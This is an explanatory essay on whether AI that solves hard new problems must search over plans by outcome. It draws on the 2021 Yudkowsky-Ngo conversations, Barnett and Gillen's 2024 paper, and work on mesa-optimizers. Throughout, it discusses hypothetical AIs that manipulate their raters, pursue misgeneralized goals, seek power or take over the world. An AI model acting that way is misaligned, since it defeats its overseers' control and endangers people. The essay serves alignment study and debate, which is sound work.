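# Does solving hard new problems require searching over plans by their outcomes?

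## What does the argument claim?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Researchers have long disagreed about AI that can do difficult new science or engineering. Some hold that such a system will in practice choose its plans by predicting their outcomes, that this kind of search finds plans its designers would never have approved, and that current training methods do not prevent this. If they are right, training a system on harmless-looking work is not enough to make it useful without also making it dangerous.

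The argument's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It took its familiar form in 2021, in a series of online conversations that began with one between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who took the more hopeful side. Two other MIRI researchers, Barnett and Gillen, later wrote out the fullest version in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* (2024).

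### Choosing by outcome

In this dispute, an AI system is *consequentialist* if it chooses actions because of their predicted outcomes. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of people going to the airport because they want to be in Oxford later. The word has no moral content here, unlike in ethics, where consequentialism is the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its results.

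Suppose two drivers have to reach the same hospital. One has written directions (left at the church, second right, straight on past the school), and the other has a map. On an ordinary day both arrive, and someone watching the cars could hardly tell which driver had which. Then the council closes a road. The directions don't cover the closure, so the first driver has no guidance. The second traces a few other routes on the map, estimates how long each would take and picks the quickest.

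The second driver is doing *plan search*, which means generating possible courses of action, predicting where each leads, and choosing one by a score on the result. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes something similar, called "agentic planning". The planner has a model of how actions cause outcomes and uses it to select actions whose outcomes rate highly. Carlsmith does not require the system to have an explicit rating formula or to plan all the time. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero qualify, but a thermostat does not.

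The *criterion* is the standard the search uses to score plans. For the driver, it is travel time. A *gap in the criterion* is a plan that scores highly but that the designers would reject. For example, if only travel time counts, the best-scoring route to the hospital may run across the school playground.

Barnett and Gillen give the idea of an outcome-based goal a mathematical form. Let $a$ stand for a system's early actions, $s$ for the later state of the world, and $g$ for whether the system has achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

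$$MI(a; g \mid s) \le \epsilon$$

where $MI$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Once an observer knows how things ended up, learning which actions led there adds almost nothing about whether the system succeeded. "Be at the hospital by noon" fits this definition. "Never break the speed limit" does not, because the car's final position leaves open how fast it went. Barnett and Gillen call rules of that sort constraints, and they expect real systems to combine the two, much as a chess player pursues checkmate within the legal moves.

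The alternative to searching is to use a *learned heuristic*, a stored response or rule of thumb, acquired in training, for choosing an action without comparing outcomes at the time. The nearest human parallel is a reflex. Carlsmith contrasts pulling a hand off a hot stove with planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, but he warns that the distinction quickly blurs because all complex thinking consists of many small if-then steps.

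Heuristics can contain the results of a great deal of past calculation. *Amortization* means doing a computation in advance, during training, so that the system can recall the result later with little computation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the typical use, where a system must solve similar problems repeatedly and a network learns to predict the solutions, which is sometimes many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one from scratch. The sheet of directions is a small example, because somebody studied the map once so that later drivers would not have to.

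Many systems both search over plans and use learned responses. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that searches through possible moves but relies on quick estimates from a trained network to keep the search manageable. People seem to work similarly, relying on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

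### Why training does not prove search

*Training-time optimization* produces every modern neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its score. *Run-time search* is plan search that the finished system carries out while it works on a problem. It is easy to confuse the two and conclude that a system must be looking for ways to win because its developers optimized it for winning.

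That inference fails. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why with the example of a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in a bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. Most image classifiers likewise do not search for ways to reduce their errors, although training has tuned them to make few. The paper introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained network that does run a search of its own.

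From the outside, it can be hard to tell a system that chooses plans by their predicted outcomes from one that repeats what worked before. In Arbital's example, a program trained to play Pong may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves. It may just repeat the moves that won before, and its play will look purposeful as long as the game stays the same. The difference shows when conditions change. For example, natural selection shaped human desires around reproduction, but it could not respond at once when people invented birth control.

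Whether training produces a model that searches depends on the task and the training method. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so training on it need not produce search. Hubinger and colleagues expected that when developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, the result would usually be a network of finely tuned heuristics. Penalizing running time makes heuristics more likely still. A bias towards simple programs makes search more likely, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter to write down than every turn of one long maze. Even then, training proceeds by small improvements, so it may be unable to reach a search routine that helps only once most of it is in place.

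Millidge also doubted that the architecture of networks at the time left much room for a powerful search, because a single pass ran through a fixed number of steps without loops. Millidge recognised that this doubt is much weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning and then reads it back, which has since become standard practice.

So anyone who expects run-time search needs some reason beyond the fact of training. In the pessimists' argument the reason comes from the task.

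### The premises

Nobody in the 2021 conversations numbered the steps. Yudkowsky even asked readers not to single out any point as his main argument, because what he says depends on where each listener gets stuck. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. People can specify hard new tasks only by their outcome.
2. Nobody can foresee the obstacles in these tasks, so a system cannot hold a stored response to every one.
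3. So a system capable of these tasks must choose its actions by their predicted outcomes.
4. A strong search finds plans that score well on its criterion but that its designers would reject.
5. Training does not fix the criterion precisely enough to prevent this.

Therefore such a system is dangerous by default.

Barnett and Gillen call a task *hard* if it is defined by its outcome, has a vast space of possible actions of which very few sequences succeed, and presents new and varied obstacles. They have in mind work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, a cure for cancer or the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Plenty of valuable work is not hard in this sense. They accept that an AI can write fairly simple code and be perfectly safe, and Carlsmith observes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need planning at current levels of performance. A safe and useful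 AI is therefore a counterexample to the argument only if it does hard tasks.

Premise 1 relies on the difference between telling someone how to do a task and telling them what result to achieve. A customer can give a baker exact instructions for a cake, or ask for a cake and leave the method to the baker. Only the second kind of request is possible for curing cancer, because nobody knows the steps. Success is still easy to describe: the cancer cells are gone and the patient is otherwise unharmed.

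The "must" in premise 3 depends on the case for premises 1 and 2, and it is weaker than it looks because Barnett and Gillen claim only approximate consequentialism. People give up, get distracted and flinch at heights, but are still consequentialist enough to have reshaped the planet. Barnett and Gillen also don't commit to any particular algorithm inside the system, which they expect to be "a mess". Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, define an optimizer entirely by its internal workings, so the two papers make different claims even though they can sound alike.

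Premise 4 specifies a "strong" search because a search that considers more plans is more likely to reach one that the designers never thought about. Prohibitions have limited effect. A system banned from making false statements can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them. Arbital describes a related difficulty, the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which designers rule out one bad plan and the next-best plan is often a close variant that the ban does not cover. Yudkowsky attributed the danger to the strength of the search, whatever the details of the planning. His stock example is a machine that selects for paperclips. Whether killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world, and if it would, any sufficiently powerful process that selects for paperclips will find that plan.

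Premise 5 concerns how precisely training can determine a system's goals. Feedback on behaviour cannot distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may skilfully make its way to a red object instead of a door. The fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", states this premise in its title.

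The argument depends on both of its last two premises. A search that exploits gaps does no harm if training has left no gaps worth exploiting, and a loose criterion matters much less in a system that barely searches. A reader can therefore consistently accept the first three premises and reject the conclusion.

All five have drawn objections:

- **Premise 1:** Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), replies that training can also teach a model by what process to do a task, so that it need not derive its means purely from the end.
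- **Premise 2:** On Millidge's account of amortization, a network generalizes from past solutions to new problems and so needs no separate answer for each obstacle, although Millidge doubts that this works far outside the training data.
- **Premise 3:** Ngo thought an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world.
- **Premise 4:** Ngo also asked whether training could tilt a planner so that it spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan.
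- **Premise 5:** He found obedience just as plausible a rough goal for a trained mind as making paperclips.

### "By default"

When Ngo summarized the position as a claim about what an AI "will need to" be able to do, Yudkowsky objected that "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." His claim was about the first powerful systems that existing technology would produce, which he expected to work in whatever ways were easiest to reach. He later considered whether an AI could be superhuman at designing molecular machines without also being superhuman at manipulating people. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default," and said he did not know how to do it, though he was willing to suppose that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple methods that work.

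Barnett and Gillen hedge on the same point. Many of their claims say only that a safe system is unlikely, given how developers make these systems and what the systems can do, and not that one is impossible in principle.

The conclusion is a forecast about what certain methods tend to produce, so its advocates cannot treat it as a theorem. The systems those methods have produced count as evidence for or against it. An objector cannot refute the argument by describing a safe design that somebody might one day build.

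Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, challenges this point. After more than a decade of working with AI systems, he distrusts predictions of their behaviour from first principles, and he reports that real models do not pursue one narrow goal in a "clean, consequentialist manner". He denies that theory alone shows misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. He still considers it a real risk, partly because more capable models stay coherent over longer tasks, and some of the strange behaviours that training produces may also become more persistent.

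## How did the argument arise in 2021, and how was it answered?

On 5 and 8 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in an online chat moderated by Soares. MIRI later published the logs, along with summaries that the participants wrote and corrected between sessions. Ngo began by agreeing that people would struggle to align arbitrarily capable AIs, but he was optimistic because he expected AIs to do most of the alignment work at some point. He asked what kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, and Yudkowsky answered by describing the job it would have to do.

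### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky expected that, at best, a few groups would have artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as versatile as people) to themselves for three months to two years. After that, too many people would have the code, and one of them would turn up its power until it destroyed the world. So one of the first groups would have to use its AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He called such a feat a *pivotal act*.

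His example is to build self-replicating nanomachines, release them into the open air and have them melt every GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI. He uses it to indicate how powerful the act must be, and doesn't propose doing it. He said he had a different act in mind that would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable.

Yudkowsky argued that if people could perform a pivotal act without superhuman help, they could start today, but he knew of no such act. He concluded that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to help. He thought it would be easy to make a safe system if it didn't also have to be powerful enough to save the world.

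Ngo's first candidate was an AI that does alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be worse than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo also suggested that AI might monitor every AGI project so well that the United States and China could run a joint one without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it might produce arguments and demonstrations alarming enough to make world leaders hold back progress. Yudkowsky replied that any politically feasible monitoring would fail once the know-how spread, and that the alarming arguments would require superhuman persuasion, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align.

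Ngo complained that the frame "builds in doom by default", though he accepted it for the sake of the discussion. He expected the first systems near human level to create great wealth and useful science, and the world to take AGI much more seriously by then. Yudkowsky expected that phase to last less than five years.

A lot depends on this disagreement, which is mostly about politics and timing. Someone who thinks that many modest uses of AI could add up to safety can accept everything Yudkowsky says about search and still see plenty of uses for weaker systems. The frame explains why hard tasks matter so much to him, but not why an AI must do them by searching over plans. He based that claim on a view of how intelligence works.

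### Deep and shallow patterns

Ngo distinguished between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. He suggested that a system trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world much better than people do, yet lack most of the machinery people use to pursue goals. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to him a partial example because it could do various reasoning tasks without being very "agentic".

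Yudkowsky instead thought GPT-3 had memorized a huge number of *shallow patterns*, learned heuristics that work on cases close to the training data. *Deep patterns* are ways of solving problems that carry over from one subject to another, such as setting goals and looking for ways to reach them. In his view, people prove theorems with much the same mental abilities that their ancestors used to chip stone handaxes and outwit each other.

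He described a test for shallowness: give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and watch it fail. He was about to illustrate this with a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but can't find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18 metres. He withdrew the example because Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown how close those two skills are.

Yudkowsky argued that training would produce deep patterns because a difficult problem contains many subproblems. A network could in principle learn a separate trick for each, but he expected most training processes to first find a set of overlapping patterns that works for all the subproblems.

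He compared this to building an AI that drives red cars, where red cars stand for the science that developers want and blue cars stand for taking over the world. Nobody trains the AI on blue cars, but it will be able to drive them anyway, because driving has almost nothing to do with paint. The danger therefore exists even if the AI has never driven a blue car. The developers might manage to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they won't get a skilled driver of red cars that is unable to drive blue ones.

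The comparison illustrates Yudkowsky's claim but isn't evidence for it, because Ngo doubted that science and world conquest have as much in common as red and blue cars. Yudkowsky offered some evidence elsewhere. People didn't evolve to breathe underwater or fly into space, yet they invented ways to do both, and the brain has a visual cortex but no region for car design. He had made the same point in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for each of many domains. GPT-3 later generalized more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued, and with a simpler design. Ngo agreed that this counted against Hanson, but he thought GPT-3's lack of agency also counted against Yudkowsky.

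Yudkowsky had another argument for people who could not see what the tasks have in common, which was that anyone who doesn't know how theorem-proving works will imagine it as more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people lump together abilities whose mechanisms they don't know. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would tend to assume that any creature able to see could also hear. Since ignorance about mechanisms could make people either overestimate or underestimate how separate abilities are, the argument doesn't settle much.

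### Where is the goal-seeking in a cat?

In the second conversation, Ngo tried to locate goal-seeking within an animal. He said the visual cortex recognizes patterns and doesn't appear to search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that an animal has more than a visual cortex. Something between a cat's eyes and its limbs has to find movements that will catch a mouse, and it does so in many different surroundings.

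Yudkowsky did not locate the goal-seeking in any one part of the brain, however. As far as he knew, cats don't imagine plans and compare them. When a cat misses a mouse, many small pieces of its brain may change slightly, and later it looks up the adjusted responses. No single look-up involves an obvious search, but together they favour catching the mouse, because past successes and failures shaped them and natural selection built the system that does the shaping. The goal-seeking is spread through the cat's brain and its history, and Yudkowsky warned that someone who inspected the neurons one at a time might never find it.

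A cat therefore pursues goals competently with little run-time search. Much of the work happened earlier, as in amortization. Yudkowsky added that people "do more explicitly searchy things", and that this is part of why people have spaceships and cats do not. His argument about hard new tasks needs this comparison with people, because the cat alone would support the view that an AI needs only a large enough store of well-adjusted responses.

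### Theorems, experiments and two concessions

Mathematics was Ngo's best example of a subject in which an AI might far surpass people without wanting anything from the world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematicians pursue goals throughout their work, proving smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He said an AI mathematician made of GPT-3-like parts would still need an outer program, like the one in AlphaZero, to direct its search, but that this program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He thought it plausible that a non-agentic superhuman prover of formal theorems would be much easier to build.

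He then conceded that if aliens promised to hand over a safely aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, there would be a "plausible though not certain road to saving the world". People could try to build a shallow mind that learned many proof patterns by self-play but never understood mathematics as deeply as people do. With a wide memory and a deep search, it might find a proof. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. He denied that proving the conjecture this way had much in common with asking an AI to solve alignment.

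Science worried him more than theorem-proving for three reasons:

- **Human judges:** A computer can check a formal proof. People have to read a scientific solution, understand it and decide whether it is right.
- **Hypotheses about the real world:** A theorem-prover can work without any picture of its surroundings, but a scientist has to model the world in order to explain it.
- **The design of experiments:** A scientist looks for a set-up whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. That means searching over actions by their consequences.

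Designing experiments is the activity most closely connected to plan search because it is itself plan search, even if the plans are small and the outcome is only an instrument reading.

Ngo thought that modelling the real world was a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics to people running around in bodies. He suggested that an AI might learn from Large Hadron Collider data and have very little awareness of itself. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI which only analysed data it had no part in producing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He warned that training might still produce an active scientist inside the network if that were a simple solution. He also knew of no pivotal act that needed only the analysis of old data.

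Yudkowsky made the other concession when Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from protein folding. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had made great progress on folding with only a narrow kind of intelligence. Yudkowsky said this question might be decisive for him. If nanotechnology posed no new kind of intellectual challenge, people could perhaps build an AlphaFold 3 that was just as safe as AlphaFold 2.

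He did not believe that, but he could imagine gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, building up enough shallow patterns to make an AI nanoengineer that understood its assignment but never learned generally enough to grasp "the big picture containing humans". He called this "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". His own model did not predict it, and he refused to count on any particular miracle.

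In both concessions, the AI still searches. The theorem-prover would rely on a deep search, and Yudkowsky described the imagined nanoengineer as "consequentialist". But each searches only a narrow domain, proofs or molecules, that doesn't include people. One can therefore accept that hard tasks require choosing plans by their outcomes and still ask whether the search must cover the whole world. Yudkowsky thought it would by default, but allowed that it might not.

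### Ngo's case

Ngo's first reason for doubt came from human evolution. Human ancestors constantly had to survive and compete within their tribes, so natural selection rewarded something close to a desire for power, but it did very little to adapt brains for science. Ngo concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but replied that until Ngo understood what the two abilities have in common, he would keep overestimating how good at science an AI could become without also becoming able to take over the world.

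Ngo also pointed to the "genomic bottleneck". Children don't inherit their parents' knowledge, so each generation has to relearn it, and Ngo thought this had made people better at new tasks and more agentic. Yudkowsky agreed, and also agreed that neural networks differ from people in this respect.

Ngo made a related argument about culture in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Chimpanzees evolved without a culture that accumulates across generations, he argued, so evolution wasn't selecting them for developing technology. Humans made their great leap once such a culture existed. AI systems learn from human culture, including its language, from the start of training, so later systems can't make a similar leap by acquiring it.

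Ngo also argued that agency comes in degrees. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It interprets the data brilliantly, but after a week or a month it forgets what it is doing, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky thought such limits were worth using but not enough to make an AI safe. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one.

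He also thought the amount of agency mattered less than the equipment needed to have any, just as making one mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would have been hardly easier than making millions. Ngo accepted the point about equipment but still held that an AI could have a limited ability to pursue goals, depending on its training data.

If so, AI could do a great deal before it became dangerous. Ngo expected it to be fairly safe to ask questions of an intelligence at human level, or noticeably above it, if it had not evolved to do things like take over the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he worried more about the Einstein level. He also agreed that AI already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without searching widely enough even to attempt a takeover.

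Towards the end, Ngo objected more generally that Yudkowsky was relying too much on consequentialism, a very abstract idea, just as he had relied too much on the idea of self-improving AI in his debate with Hanson. Capabilities had since grown enormously without self-improvement. Yudkowsky granted that this growth was a surprise and that he might have missed something. But he said that Ngo's impression of too much reliance on abstractions could be how it feels from the inside not to grasp one, and that Hanson had been trusting worse abstractions of his own.

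That reply could defend almost any theory. Ngo later asked for advance predictions because he was not convinced that the concept was precise enough to produce any. In his final assessment, he said the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. Both the request and the assessment are in the log in which Shah and Yudkowsky continued the discussion.

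### How far can shallow systems go?

In a later conversation from the same series, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to turn the disagreement about shallow patterns into a prediction. Ngo expected AI to be better at scientific research than the least able people before it reached general intelligence. Those people are general intelligences too, with brains much like Einstein's. Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI could beat them and still never match a good scientist, because its limit would have to fall in the small gap between two very similar kinds of brain.

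Yudkowsky avoided the coincidence by placing the limit lower. He suspected that AI trained by gradient descent without much general intelligence would not reach the bottom of the human range. Ngo called that a strong prediction.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test. Ngo asked about a future GPT that could hold a reasonable position in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that a system could do this by paraphrasing points it had read, and that this had nothing to do with inventing a handaxe or designing nanotechnology. He asked whether its points would be new. Ngo objected that this would be hard to verify, and that most professors may never have made a new argument.

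They also disagreed about sudden change. Yudkowsky thought that complicated histories usually contain thresholds, as human history did with language or culture, and that the history of AI would have some too. Ngo replied that people will fill in for whatever AI can't yet do, which should smooth out its effects. He said early humans would have developed more gradually if they'd had another intelligent species to learn culture from.

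Soares described the remaining disagreement as "how useful will the 'shallow' stuff get before dangerous things happen". In notes on the September conversations, Soares admitted being surprised by how far shallow memorization had already gone, but still predicted that it would not be enough to save or destroy the world.

### Shah's summary and Yudkowsky's corrections

On 6 November 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, emailed the two debaters a draft summary for a newsletter. It gave Yudkowsky's reasoning in four steps. First, developers will keep improving AI until AGI either destroys the world or performs a pivotal act. Second, both outcomes require high-impact plans, and the simplest way to produce those is to forecast consequences, consider obstacles and search for ways around them, so a long list of shallow heuristics probably won't be enough. Third, developers select systems for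 impressive results, which does not determine what goals the plans serve, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and gain power. Fourth, none of the methods proposed so far seems to prevent this.

Yudkowsky corrected it line by line:

- Shah had introduced the steps as his "main argument". Yudkowsky rejected that label, as he did in his request to readers. The Alignment Newsletter (2022) printed "His argument in this dialogue".
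- The draft predicted catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals". Yudkowsky did not want to exclude other kinds of solution, and proposed saying that catastrophe should be expected "by default".
- The draft had him call it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do better alignment research than people. He said it was "just not plausible". Such work is dangerous because of its power, however the AI does it, and asking for a weak system to do it safely is like asking for "nonwet water".

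Shah had chosen the word "plausible" because of the passage about the nanoengineer. The two statements are compatible if what matters is the breadth of subjects an AI has to think about. A nanoengineer might never think about people, but according to Yudkowsky, an AI that solves alignment has to think about both AI and human psychology.

Ngo also objected to limiting his case to "narrow AI", because he was talking about every system below world-destroying levels of intelligence and agency, including general ones that only answer questions. He rejected a line suggesting that people would carry out only the good plans, saying that plenty of people would use narrow AI to do things that could destroy the world.

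### Gradual deepening

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that developers will eventually build systems that produce such plans. They disagreed about how AI would get there. Shah expected that "the heuristics get less and less shallow" gradually and continuously until they produce the plans Yudkowsky had in mind. To Shah, Yudkowsky seemed to expect a sharper change from a large collection of heuristics to a system that really plans.

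If Shah is right, developers will be able to study systems that are partly deep and not yet lethal, but if the change is sharp, the systems they can safely test may be too different from the dangerous ones. Shah suspected that much of the confidence in doom came from the belief that people can learn "approximately nothing" about superintelligence from weaker systems. Yudkowsky did not go that far. He said the researchers in the 1950s Dartmouth project, which failed to produce strong AI over a summer, learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but did not learn how to build AGI the following year.

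On 6 November, a day before that exchange, Yudkowsky had asked Shah what a safely narrow AI could do for alignment research. Shah suggested an assistant that gives the parts of a neural network names people can understand, one that rewrites a network as readable code, and one that searches for inputs on which another AI behaves badly. Yudkowsky had listed similar ideas himself and thought they would fall short. He said better transparency would give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to stop the systems from planning it. Shah pointed out that developers could also train a system on the bad inputs an assistant found.

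On 13 November, Yudkowsky and Shah discussed whether training on text could produce deep patterns. Yudkowsky used "GPT-5" to mean a then-hypothetical large language model trained on text and human ratings of its answers. He did not expect such a model to design interesting new things before a differently built system ended the world. He argued that people learned to investigate causes by handling objects, and he saw no series of small steps by which a network could learn to do so from text alone. Shah thought training on text would eventually produce the deep patterns, though more slowly than other approaches.

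They agreed that a model that successfully predicts new scientific reasoning would somehow have to do science, just as a model that predicts text about multiplication must somehow multiply. Shah accepted that this would involve working backwards from a goal, as a human scientist does.

Shah then turned to the most important question, which was why these abilities would serve a bad goal. Yudkowsky's answers often seemed circular to Shah. They showed that a capable system with a misaligned goal would remove people who got in its way, which Shah already believed, but they didn't explain where the misaligned goal would come from.

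The conversation stopped there, and Yudkowsky gave two answers in February 2022. He first argued that training produces goals that happen to agree with the training objective in familiar conditions. In new conditions, the system's skill at reaching goals carries over further than that agreement does. Humans, for example, build Moon rockets without trying to maximize their number of descendants.

The second answer was that the training signal contains systematic errors because it comes from people with biases. A system that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that manipulating the raters also produces them, so even perfect learning from the signal would be fatal. This answer assumes that the system ends up pursuing the ratings themselves, but not that it misunderstands anything. Shah had suggested earlier that an AGI might already understand human concepts from its training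 on text, and that gradient descent might then connect its goals to the right concepts.

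## Why would unforeseen obstacles require search?

In 2021 Yudkowsky relied mostly on comparisons, such as the cat and the red car, to explain why capable systems would pursue goals. Barnett and Gillen instead ask what a system would need to finish a project that would take many people several years, and they try to show that ready-made responses would not be enough.

### Tasks that people can define only by the result

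Their examples include the Apollo Program, the Human Genome Project and the development of quantum mechanics. Much of the work in such projects has to happen in order, because each discovery changes what the researchers should do next, so nobody can write out the instructions beforehand.

Barnett and Gillen have in mind an AI that speeds up research about thirtyfold. At that pace the AI does about 97% of the work, which leaves people little time to supply the steps as the project goes along and give the AI only small jobs.

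The obstacles also vary widely. The designer of a fusion rocket has to test the steel and, if it is poor, renegotiate with the supplier or find a new one. A programming assistant sometimes has to track down a hardware fault that has nothing to do with its code. An AI mathematician may need to invent a new notation before people can follow its results. According to Barnett and Gillen, the successful responses are alike in that they still lead to the desired result. The more the obstacles vary, the harder it is to describe good responses by anything other than that result, such as a list of steps.

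Their formula for an outcome goal, $MI(a; g \mid s) \le \epsilon$, reflects this by tying success to the later state of the world alone. They give a mirror-image formula for constraints. Let $c$ stand for whether the system kept to a constraint, $a$ for its early actions, $s_{0}$ for the states of the world during those actions, and $s$ for the later state. Then

$$MI(s; c \mid a, s_{0}) \le \epsilon$$

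Here the observer already knows what the system did and what happened around it at the time, so learning how things turned out adds almost nothing. A surgeon's goal that the patient recover fits the formula for outcomes, while the rule that surgeons wash their hands before operating fits the one for constraints, because the surgeon has kept or broken it before anyone knows whether the patient will recover.

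The line between the two depends partly on how someone describes the world. If the later state includes a video of the sink that shows whether the surgeon washed, the hand-washing rule also fits the formula for outcomes. Barnett and Gillen say their definition works better if the later state covers only facts relevant to the goal. That helps, but someone still has to judge which facts are relevant.

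A more serious objection to premise 1 is that people can define many technical problems without mentioning the real future. The rules of chess define checkmate, and a proof checker defines a valid proof. Perhaps engineering can work the same way, with a simulator that scores each design. A network trained on such scores would not need to predict what its answers will do to the world. Modelling those effects would only add complexity, and training tends to find simpler solutions.

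This seems right for chess and formal proofs, but a useful rocket has to fly outside the simulator. If the real metal is weaker than the simulated metal, the rocket breaks up, so somebody has to account for the real metal. Nobody knows how to define a cure for cancer without mentioning patients' later health. Engineers can make a simulator more realistic by adding suppliers, budgets and officials who might cancel the project. But a search inside that simulator could find designs that score well because of their effect on the simulated officials, and those designs might have the same effect on real officials.

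So premise 1 is more convincing for a whole project than for its parts. An engineer can give an AI the design of a fuel pump's shape as a closed problem with a fixed test. Barnett and Gillen's case is weakest if people can divide most of a hard task into problems like that. If the AI has to divide the task, people can again define its job only by the result.

### The cost of preparing for everything

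Barnett and Gillen give two arguments against relying on stored responses. One is about the amount of computation required. They assume that working out how to overcome an obstacle takes some computation, whether the system does it during training or later. If there are a million possible obstacles and the system will meet 50 of them, preparing for all of them takes 20,000 times as much computation as waiting to see which ones turn up and working out only those.

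However, developers train a system once and then run many copies of it. If 100,000 copies each meet 50 obstacles, they meet five million in total, and preparing for the million possible obstacles in advance takes less computation than handling each one as it arises. This is the usual argument for amortization. The argument that search saves computation is therefore strongest for rare obstacles, which most copies will never meet.

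Even if preparing responses in advance took few resources, the training process would still have to cover the obstacles in some form. An entirely new kind of obstacle may therefore have no stored response that fits. A system that has stored the outcome it is aiming for can at least try to understand the obstacle and work out a response.

Barnett and Gillen add that research regularly requires facts and skills the system lacked when its training ended. It may need a physical constant nobody has measured, or a mathematical method nobody has invented. In those cases, even unlimited computing power during training would not have produced the right response, because the necessary information did not exist.

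Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a similar point in 2021. Ngo suggested that following rules might be a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky asked why, then, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A rulebook that worked as well as a general intelligence would need a "vast number of rules", each specifying what to do after a particular observation.

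Ngo agreed and said his original claim had been far too general. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, commented that following rules also makes people easier to trust, and that others will accept some loss of competence in exchange.

### Twenty steps with ten obstacles each

Suppose a project has 20 steps, and at each step one of ten possible obstacles will appear. If the right response to an obstacle doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere in the project, 20 × 10 = 200 rules are enough, one for each obstacle at each step. A system that had memorized these rules would finish the project every time without predicting anything.

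Now suppose that the responses depend on one another. A late delivery at step 3 calls for a cheaper material at step 9, unless the budget was already cut at step 5. The number of rules then depends on how far these connections reach:

| The right response depends on | Entries in the rulebook |
|---|---|
| The current obstacle only | 200 |
| The current obstacle and the one before | 1,910 |
| The current obstacle and the two before | 18,110 |
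| All 20 obstacles together | 10²⁰ |

A computer that worked out a billion cases a second would take more than 3,000 years to fill in the last rulebook. But each run of the project involves only one of those combinations, so a system that can work out its responses along the way never has to compute the other entries.

The number is large only when the connections are long. Engineers try hard to keep them short, for example by using standard parts, so that a change to the engine doesn't force a change to the radio. A project with thousands of possible obstacles may still need only a modest set of rules if each problem affects only the part where it started. Applying Barnett and Gillen's argument to a particular task therefore requires showing that its obstacles interact widely or are of a new kind, not just that there are many of them.

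Wide interaction also makes search difficult. If the system can choose from ten responses at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans for a single combination of obstacles, as many as the entries in the largest rulebook. No search can compare them all, so it has to skip almost every plan and needs some way of guessing which ones to skip. Search systems usually use learned heuristics for this, so an example that rules out a system made only of stored responses also rules out one that only searches.

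### Between the table and the search

Barnett and Gillen argue that a system cannot have memorized a strategy for every obstacle, so it must be able to calculate strategies "on-the-fly". But a system can calculate a response without comparing outcomes.

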